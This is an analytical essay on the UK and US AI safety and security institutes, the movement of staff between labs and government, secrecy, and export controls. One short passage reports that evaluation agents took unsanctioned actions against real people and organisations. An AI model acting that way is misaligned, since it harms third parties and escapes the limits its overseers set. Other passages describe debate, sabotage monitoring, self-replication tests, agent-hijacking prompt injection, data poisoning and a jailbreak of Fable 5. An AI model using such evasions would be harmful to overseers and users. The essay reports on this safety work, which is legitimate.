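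Kyle gave rising capabilities as one reason for the new focus, telling Onwurah that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over 18 months. The AI Safety Institute had evidence for this, reporting that language models went from answering about 5% of 101 microbiology questions correctly in 2021 to 60% in 2023. Better models are a good reason to do more research on weapons, but not to stop studying bias, because a more capable model can discriminate just as much and more people are likely to use it.

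Politics explains that part better. Kyle argued that the public didn't expect such an institute to decide what counts as bias, and that its scientists were not politicians. Donald Trump had returned to office less than a month earlier, and that June his commerce secretary complained about censorship in the name of national security. A British minister might well have wanted to keep the institute out of that argument, but this is a guess, since Kyle didn't mention it in his statements.

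The researchers' influence is much easier to see in the institute's methods. Its agenda promised a safety case based on debate, a technique that Irving and colleagues had published in 2018, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too complex to check alone. The agenda also named a flaw to fix in this technique. A dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. Ministers chose to study loss of control, but they and GCHQ are very unlikely to have chosen this method. Without Irving, the institute would probably still have had an alignment programme, but one based on different mathematics.

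The control research has similar origins. Redwood's 2023 demonstration used one model to watch another for sabotage, and the institute later built a team around such experiments. Some of its first researchers had come from Redwood. But Redwood was also a partner, so the method could have reached the institute without anyone changing jobs. The same is true of the self-replication tests, which METR had run on the labs' models before the institute had its own.

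A comparison with the US centre suggests that the official remit matters a great deal. Paul Christiano, who ran the centre's safety work from 2024, worried about loss of control at least as much as anyone at the UK institute, yet the centre's public list of priorities didn't include it. The UK institute kept it on its list through a change of government, a change of name and a year under a director from GCHQ. Two institutions are too few to prove a rule, and the US centre may do work it doesn't publish. But if the personal views of senior researchers decided which risks a testing body studied, one would expect the opposite result.

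### Heidy Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf evaluated Codex for OpenAI and then worked with the British taskforce while at Trail of Bits. By February 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

The taskforce's work with Trail of Bits is an example of the testing she knew from the inside. The consultancy's experts split a cyberattack into tasks, such as finding a weakness and stealing data, and compared a language model's performance on each with an expert's. The AI Safety Institute concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. It also admitted that the comparison relied on experts' judgement and that nobody had measured how novices did without a model.

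When the government renamed the institute, Khlaaf took the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She argued that these uses could damage national security, because the models have security weaknesses and an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get the systems approved before they were ready. She wanted independent testing to the standard of safety-critical systems, insulated from industry partnerships.

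Her objection depends on two meanings of "safety". In aviation or nuclear power, engineers decide in advance how often a system may fail, and the builder has to show that it meets that limit before anyone uses it. AI safety testers more often ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control. A model could pass every test of that kind and still confuse a school with a barracks. If a defence ministry accepted those results as evidence that the model was safe for military use, it would be replacing a strict standard with a loose one, and this would be easier to miss because both are called "safety".

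The institute's documents only partly support her. Its published agenda has no programme for approving military AI. Kyle said the defence laboratory helps assess what frontier models can do in dangerous areas of science, which is a reason to involve defence scientists even if the army never buys an AI model. However, the agenda doesn't detail that work, so outsiders can't confirm its extent. The institute's safeguards researchers also study some of the weaknesses that worried Khlaaf, including hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and attacks that corrupt a model's training data.

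The institute still uses established safety engineering techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Safety cases come from the same tradition. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut until its operator makes an adequate safety case, but the institute has no such power over labs, and no lab has to submit one. Its researchers write "sketches" of safety cases for hypothetical systems.

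Khlaaf is right that the institute's tests fall well short of safety-critical standards, but that was already true before the government renamed it. In 2024 the institute described its tests as preliminary and said it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The danger she identified comes mostly from how people interpret the results. A minister or general could treat testing by the institute as approval, despite the institute's caveats.

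Her point about industry has better support. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic to use AI in public services and the economy, and quoted Dario Amodei on both subjects. A different government unit made the agreement, and the press release doesn't show that anyone softened a test. But the government was seeking Anthropic's help with economic growth on the same day it promised stricter scrutiny of Anthropic's products.

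### Money, access and attention

Supporters of the security label can reply that it brought work on severe risks the money, access and attention it needed. Finance ministers understand threats to national security, and few will cut a budget for stopping biological weapons. On this view, alignment researchers benefited from working in the same institution as people who study cybercrime.

Britain's November 2026 Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the institute's share, and most of the money could go to cyber defence. It also came after a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said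 there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, The Straits Times reported. Attacks on this scale would probably have led to new funding regardless of the institute's name.

The US centre had an even stronger security focus, but its budget stayed at about $10 million a year. A security label isn't enough to attract funding unless ministers or legislators want to pay.

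Fear of what new models could do seems to have mattered more for the two testing bodies' access to them than whether the bodies had "safety" in their names. Both had secured their first promises of access by 2024, before either name lost the word. The further American agreements of May 2026 followed the alarm over Mythos.

The evidence on attention is more favourable, though it doesn't quite fit the argument. The warning that reached the prime minister in November 2026 was about loss of control, a subject one might have expected a security institute to neglect. In response, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and made human control of AI a central aim of Britain's G20 presidency. The institute's standing as a security body may have helped its directors get a hearing. They could also point to a new development, the increasing use of AI by AI companies to build their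 next models. They wrote in their letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

Burnham called for a G20 compact on AI "safety", which returned the word to the centre of British policy less than two years after Kyle removed it from the institute's name. His four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. None of them mentions discrimination, so the earlier focus on bias has not returned.

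## Effects on secrecy and publication

University researchers build careers on publishing, lab researchers usually need their employer's approval to publish, and intelligence officers who publish secrets can go to prison. Secrecy grew after 2023, both at the labs and in American government testing, but more because of competition between companies and instructions from White House officials than because people who changed jobs brought stricter habits with them. Part of the AI safety field had already chosen secrecy in 2018.

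### Four kinds of secrecy

Suppose an outside tester finds a prompt that makes a lab's unreleased model break into a records system that many hospitals use. Four kinds of secrecy could keep this finding from the public.

| Kind | Who imposes it | What it would cover here | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial confidentiality | The lab | The model's existence, abilities and release date | The lab |
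| Voluntary withholding | Whoever made the finding | The prompt and the steps of the attack | The same person or team |
| Non-disclosure terms | The lab, in its contract with the tester | Anything the tester learned through its access | The lab, unless the contract sets an end date |
| Classification | The state | The whole result, for example if spies already exploit the same flaw | An official with the power to declassify it |

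All four could apply at once, and ending one leaves the others in place. Once the lab launches the model, it has no reason to hide that the model exists, but the prompt stays dangerous until the hospitals fix their software. Even then, the contract might forbid the tester from describing what happened.

Outsiders can't tell from a lab's silence why it is withholding information, so a lab worried about competitors can claim to be worried about terrorists. Sometimes the motives are mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

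A tester who breaks a contract risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, while someone who leaks classified material risks prosecution. Americans who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence also generally have to submit later writing on related subjects for government review, for life. A researcher who spent two years on classified AI tests and then returned to a university would still have to do this. This requirement is probably the most direct way for a job move to spread secrecy, though it wouldn't affect someone who had done only unclassified work at the US centre.

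### Secrecy before the moves

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the first organisations to work on alignment, announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Under the policy, which executive director Nate Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

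Soares worried that ideas about how to build a safe AI system might also help others build a more powerful one. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. But secrecy meant that outsiders could no longer check most of the work, and donors had to take its quality on trust.

MIRI had no product to protect when it chose to withhold research, five years before governments began hiring safety researchers for their testing bodies. Some researchers therefore arrived in government already believing that a finding can be too dangerous to publish.

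At the labs, competition was probably a bigger influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It divides credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

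| Institution | Papers, adjusted for shared authorship | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The companies wrote about 30% of these papers but received about 60% of the citations, so other researchers lose a lot when a company stops publishing. Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence" of a broad fall in publication between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They mention the suggestion that DeepMind was withholding research for competitive reasons, and add that it had also changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

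This is fairly weak evidence of growing secrecy across the industry. Google DeepMind wrote nearly two-thirds of the company papers, so its decline could account for most of any fall in the companies' total. Publication could also appear to fall across companies if the database did not yet include all recent papers. The study left out system cards, the long documents in which labs describe how they tested a new model. A lab that moved its safety results from papers into system cards would seem to publish less even if it revealed as much as before.

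Former intelligence officers are unlikely to have caused the decline. OpenAI didn't appoint Paul Nakasone to its board until mid-2024 or hire its FBI veteran until 2025, and the steepest fall was at a different company.

### The US centre's halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre's staff were expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

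A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed part of its website describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. The department gave no explanation.

Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack. It is a weaker reason to withhold a score, from which an attacker learns little beyond which model to try, and it is no reason to hide that a company has agreed to testing.

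The Associated Press was too broad when it reported in November, in the article on ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the halt became public, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), has 21 pages and compares the model with named American ones. It found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before.

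A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, followed six days later. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, which the assessment does not name. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

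The centre later published an assessment of a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, along with practices for handling incidents and draft guidance on measuring uplift, according to NIST's list of its releases. It seems to have published no report devoted to an American model since the June 2026 instruction, but such reports were already rare. The latest on the list is a joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute from late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Under Trump, the evaluations the centre published had mostly been of Chinese models. The June instruction may have blocked reports on American models that the centre was about to release, or it may have formalised an existing practice.

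### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd had asked the White House about the halt on 26 June. He wanted the centre's research published "to the extent possible" so that other researchers could build on the results and businesses could use them to avoid insecure Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together, so his request allowed for both secret and public testing.

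On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons officials had blocked the centre's reports and removed the page on testing agreements, and requested a reply by 1 September.

Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna also cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included such findings, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all.

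There is no obvious security reason for this omission, since a finding that a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would not help hackers. The centre may have lacked the staff to do the tests, or officials may have wanted to avoid annoying Beijing, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

### What the executive order changed

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process separate from the centre. It did not transfer the centre's work to classified agencies or ban publication, and its text does not mention the centre.

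The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting others. NIST, the centre's parent, is only consulted on the design of the process.

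Developers can voluntarily give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government's testers must accept requirements on confidentiality, non-disclosure and insider risk that protect the companies' secrets. A single result could be both classified and covered by a non-disclosure term.

The agencies can share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd took this to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate, but the order's wording could also mean that the three agencies decide together.

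In practice, classified agencies have taken over part of the centre's field, though the centre keeps its formal duties. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by late August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The centre's official mission still includes leading "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST. The order's benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so it gives the centre no reason to stop reporting on chemical or biological risks.

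There is a case for keeping some of the benchmark secret. If the questions were public, a lab could train its model to pass, and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But if the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the agencies to test well, whereas other researchers can criticize a weak public test. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the agencies will test well. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and removed nearly all of its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead work on AI risks in general.

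The secrecy also covers the rules of the programme. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Publishing the rules on who takes part and what companies promise would be much less dangerous than publishing test questions. Without those rules, nobody outside can tell whether a company that released a model early broke its promise.

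The cyber director instructed the centre and the president gave the NSA a new task, neither of which required a researcher to move into an intelligence agency.

### What the UK institute publishes

UK AISI had a director from GCHQ for about a year and published a good deal during that time. If intelligence officers brought secrecy with them, one would expect to see it there. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the institute's first public analysis of trends across two years of frontier testing. The institute also evaluated Mythos within days of the announcement, and then GPT-5.5.

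The institute named both American models and published their scores. On the institute's hardest hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours. Neither model could break into a simulated industrial control system. These results are public and can be read in China, so the US centre would protect very little by withholding similar figures.

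The labs publish some of the institute's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that the US centre found. Publishing findings this way is useful, but the companies choose how to describe the problems.

The institute also gives away some of its tools. In May 2024 it released Inspect, software that anyone can use to build and run tests of language models. A more recent tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. Other researchers can use these tools to look for mistakes in the institute's methods, which they can't do with a classified benchmark.

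The AI Security Institute has even disclosed an embarrassing incident in which its AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. To protect its reputation, it could have told only the people affected and its ministers.

But the institute is selective about what it releases. In early 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so nobody could manipulate the tests, and would withhold proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. That May it reported results for five models under the names of colours, so readers couldn't tell which company had made each one. The AI Security Institute's 2026 comparison of open and closed models drew on internal tests from 2025. Its experts let a reporter describe how they got a chatbot to explain anthrax production, but they didn't make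 the recipe public.

Most of this withholding looks reasonable, because readers need to know that the chatbot's safeguards failed but don't need to know how to make anthrax. However, only the institute and the labs know what was left out. The institute relies on the labs' goodwill for access, so it has a motive to soften bad results, and readers can't tell whether it withheld a finding for safety or to keep a lab cooperative.

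### Offices, vetting and monitoring at the labs

The labs have also become more secretive towards their own staff. OpenAI puts up "tented spaces" in its offices and restricts entry with turnstiles, according to the Financial Times investigation that Constantin summarises. It also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and sets different access rules for each area. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk (employees who might steal or leak secrets).

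These are forms of compartmentalisation, an old practice in intelligence agencies. Each person sees only what they need for their job, so one spy or careless employee can reveal only part of the information.

The labs' two main kinds of technical secret are model weights and training methods. A security team can limit which computers hold the weights and watch for anyone copying them. Training methods are harder to guard because an engineer can remember an idea that took a year and a lot of money to discover, and explain it to a new employer in a conversation. Turnstiles and closed buildings help by reducing the number of people who learn the idea.

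The labs have reason to fear that spies could get these secrets by hacking the company, placing someone on its staff or pressuring an existing employee. The Financial Times also described a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking Palantir employees. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo told US agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

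Former intelligence and police officers are more likely to have influenced these security practices than to have contributed to the decline in publication, because the labs hired them to work on security. The labs would have tightened security without them, but might have done it later or less competently. No lab has published its security rules from before and after these hires, which could show the difference.

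### Collaboration, nationality and whistleblowing

Compartmentalizing information can hinder safety research. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know how colleagues trained it, but may not have access to their work. Universities also lose access. Academic partners of AI companies typically need corporate approval before they publish, according to Strauss and colleagues.

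People can disagree about what counts as a leak, as the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a former member of its alignment staff, in April 2024. By his account, the stated reason was that he had shared a document on preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He had also told the board that the company's defences against foreign spies were too weak. OpenAI denied firing him for raising this concern. Stronger security rules, though in line with what he had asked for, would make such a document harder to share.

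Foreign researchers have the most to lose from restrictions on access to models. According to the Brennan Center, the export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national". Read literally, this included Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who could have lost access to models they had helped to build. Anthropic took the models down for everyone, so the episode did not show how a lab would work if only some of its staff were allowed to use its models.

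A lab can check every applicant's identity without treating nationalities differently, but if it gave Chinese-born staff fewer permissions, it would lose talented people and might still miss spies with American passports. Nobody has published how many researchers the labs have rejected or restricted because of their nationality, so the size of the loss is unknown. Government clearance rules create a similar problem, but applicants can read them in advance.

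Insider-risk monitoring may also discourage whistleblowers. Software that flags unusual downloads can't distinguish an employee collecting files for a foreign government from one collecting evidence for a regulator. Employees with a legal right to report a danger may still be afraid to if they know a former intelligence officer is watching the logs.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In 2025, California passed a law to protect certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The law helps someone who takes a warning to the authorities, but not a researcher who wants to discuss an odd result with a friend at a university.

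### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery quiet before any government made them. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence from experiments in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

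In February Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish measurements of the neutrons released by fission. Szilard and Enrico Fermi delayed their own papers. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway in March, and in April it published an estimate of about 3.5 new neutrons per fission. Szilard and Fermi then saw no point in waiting and released their results. Also in April, after reading the French work, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

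A second attempt in 1940 went better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee through the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on fission before publication. Authors agreed to hold back sensitive papers, some of which appeared only after the war. Fermi had already withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on very scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, since another German scientist suspected the impurities and the army also worried about the cost of purer graphite.

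Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

The failure of 1939 is relevant to AI because a single group undid everyone else's restraint by publishing. If five labs withhold a training method and a sixth publishes it, the method is public. Flyorov's inference also applies. If a testing body that regularly reported on biological risks suddenly stopped, foreign governments would probably guess why.

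But Szilard wanted to hide a few measurements that nobody could obtain without a laboratory, while anyone can learn a good deal about a released AI model by paying for a subscription. Publication can also protect people from an AI model, because a hospital that hears about a software flaw can fix it. It couldn't protect them from an atomic bomb in that way. And Szilard had to persuade physicists to act against their professional interest in publishing first, whereas a lab that withholds a training method also keeps an advantage over its rivals. The comparison supports caution about particular technical details but gives little support to a general halt on publishing model evaluations.

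### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

The dispute over cryptography is a closer match and also involved the NSA. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. Then Martin Hellman at Stanford, a group at MIT and others began publishing methods that anyone could use to keep messages secret, including from the NSA.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. He wrote as a private member, and the agency said he had acted alone. MIT temporarily stopped mailing a paper on its new code to people who had requested it. At a conference that October, Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two students' papers for them because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend in court.

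The following year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, making it a crime for him to discuss his invention. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that the agency's work needed some protection, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the NSA and academics together.

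In February 1981, the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but the author could refuse. A small committee would advise on disagreements. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraint would harm research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

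Open research continued, and the public methods later protected online banking and shopping. Secrecy would have made the NSA's work easier for a while but harmed everyone who needed good encryption. AI testing has the same conflict. An intelligence agency may want to exploit a flaw in a widely used model, while the public needs it fixed. The present arrangement makes the NSA a judge of which models are dangerous, although it also has an interest in using them.

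Voluntary review might suit some AI safety papers, such as a university study of how models could help with biological weapons. A reviewer could ask the researchers to remove dangerous instructions and leave the conclusions alone. It would work less well for pre-deployment testing, because the lab controls the model being tested. The cryptographers owned their ideas and could publish over the NSA's objections, but a tester who publishes over a lab's objections may never get access to another unreleased model.

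## Effects on policy and independence

People who moved between labs, think tanks and government worked on several major AI policies, but it is often unclear how much they influenced those policies. In the table below, a link is "documented" if it is based on official records or a named participant's account, "reported" if it is based on journalists' sources, and "inferred" if it fits the dates and the people but nobody has confirmed it.

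| Policy | Documented | Reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, 2022 | Researchers who had argued for controls joined the White House and worked on them | Tarun Chhabra got the departments to cooperate | Without them the controls would have come later or covered less |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Geoffrey Irving advised on the wording | Nothing further | His advice made the promises more precise |
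| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | A former OpenAI researcher led the US centre's safety work when it signed the first two | Nothing further | His contacts made the labs readier to sign |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, 2026 | The Commerce Department imposed and withdrew them | The US centre and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes | A company with better relations would have got more time |

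### The chip controls of 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the policy to a small group. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment. They wrote them at CSET, which Jason Matheny then led. Chris McGuire had led research at a national commission on AI that recommended export controls in 2021. By that year all five had joined the administration.

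Their instructions dated from the presidential transition and covered chipmaking equipment. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips. They also used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop foreign factories from supplying China instead. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect who got four departments to work with the White House.

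The early instructions suggest that the administration wanted equipment controls and hired people who had already written about them. Those hires seem to have had more influence on the addition of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls arguing in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He couldn't prove this when he reached the White House, and he credits Sullivan with listening when few people there cared about AI.

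The first Trump administration had used this approach before the group did, applying the foreign direct product rule to the Chinese company Huawei and pressing the Dutch government to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Sullivan was also an architect of the controls, according to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022). Without the CSET researchers, some further controls on equipment would probably still have come, but a ban on selling AI chips nearly two months before the release of ChatGPT seems much less likely.

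Most of these people were policy researchers who had never worked at a lab. The labs' main contribution may have been a 2020 paper, which Buchanan said was the strongest technical signal. In it, Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic set out mathematically how AI improves with more computing power. The idea reached the White House without any of them taking a government job.

### Seoul and the testing agreements

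The evidence for Irving's part in the Seoul commitments is his own account in *Reflections on AISI*, where he describes his task as getting the technical details right. He started in April 2024 and the companies made the commitments in May, so others had presumably settled the main points. Precise wording still matters in a voluntary commitment, because a company can interpret a vague one to suit itself. No public draft shows which words Irving changed, or whether he made the commitments stricter or only clearer.

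The US centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when Paul Christiano led its safety work. The labs may well have found it easier to trust a former colleague with an unreleased model. But alarm about Mythos explains the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI better than personal ties do. Those three companies signed under Chris Fall, who had no known lab career, weeks after Straight Arrow News and others reported Collin Burns's removal over his ties to Anthropic.

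Former lab staff could matter more after the signing, because they know what to ask for. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the US government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and engineers to work beside the government's testers. A tester who has never seen a lab's safeguards from the inside might not think to request access to them or help from the engineers.

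### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June.

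The next day, on Trump's instructions, Howard Lutnick called Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to shut everyone out. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei phoned back that night when he realised this, and Lutnick told him that shutting everyone out was the goal. Lawfare described the letter as the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that an executive order signed ten days earlier had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

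Lutnick's Commerce Department led the technical talks. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, assessed the risk that the wrong people would get access to the models. The national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. A US official told Axios that the US centre and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to more fixes.

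Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, Lutnick let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees back onto Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

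It is unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It also reported that the US centre's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That could be true even if the centre rejected the first fixes, since a strong system can still have a specific weakness. The centre seems to have published no report of its own that would settle the matter.

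### Shared backgrounds or personal conflict

Relations were already bad because of the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without being threatened. Officials also resented Anthropic for dismissing Amazon's findings in a blog post and for choosing an outside expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

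Technical staff did much to end the dispute. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists, and three of the company's senior technical staff were due to meet Commerce officials on the first Monday. Knowing the model evidently helped. There is no sign that having once worked in the same place also helped, and neither Axios account credits the settlement to a former official at Anthropic or a former lab employee in government.

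Personal conflict probably mattered more, mainly to how suddenly the government acted. The evidence for this comes largely from anonymous officials, who had acted on a disputed report and had a reason to blame Anthropic's manners. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Dislike of the company can't explain everything, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold when Anthropic's models returned, and OpenAI was in daily technical talks about releasing it. Officials were worried about hacking by any advanced model, and they were harshest with the company they trusted least.

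### Why governments want people from the labs

Governments can't judge systems they don't understand, and much of the expertise is in the labs. The chip controls show how a technical mistake can weaken a policy. The first rules defined the banned chips in a way that let Nvidia design two slightly different ones, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. The government took a year to ban those too. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, in hindsight, he would have started with performance density, the measure used in the later rules.

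In the June shutdown, officials could have tested whether Fable gave attackers anything they couldn't get from models already on sale. If they had known the answer on 11 June, they might have given Anthropic a week to fix the flaw. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests, but it is unclear from the article whether officials had the results before Lutnick called.

Governments can also lose expertise quickly. By 2025 the second Trump administration had gutted the National Security Council, and specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. A former official compared the result to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists", according to The Wire China.

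Critics can reply that the government doesn't have to recruit its technical experts from the companies it oversees. The chip controls owed more to a university think tank than to any lab. This argument is good for export policy, where much of the information is public, but weaker for testing unreleased models, because few people outside the labs have built or attacked the newest safeguards.

### Objections from left and right

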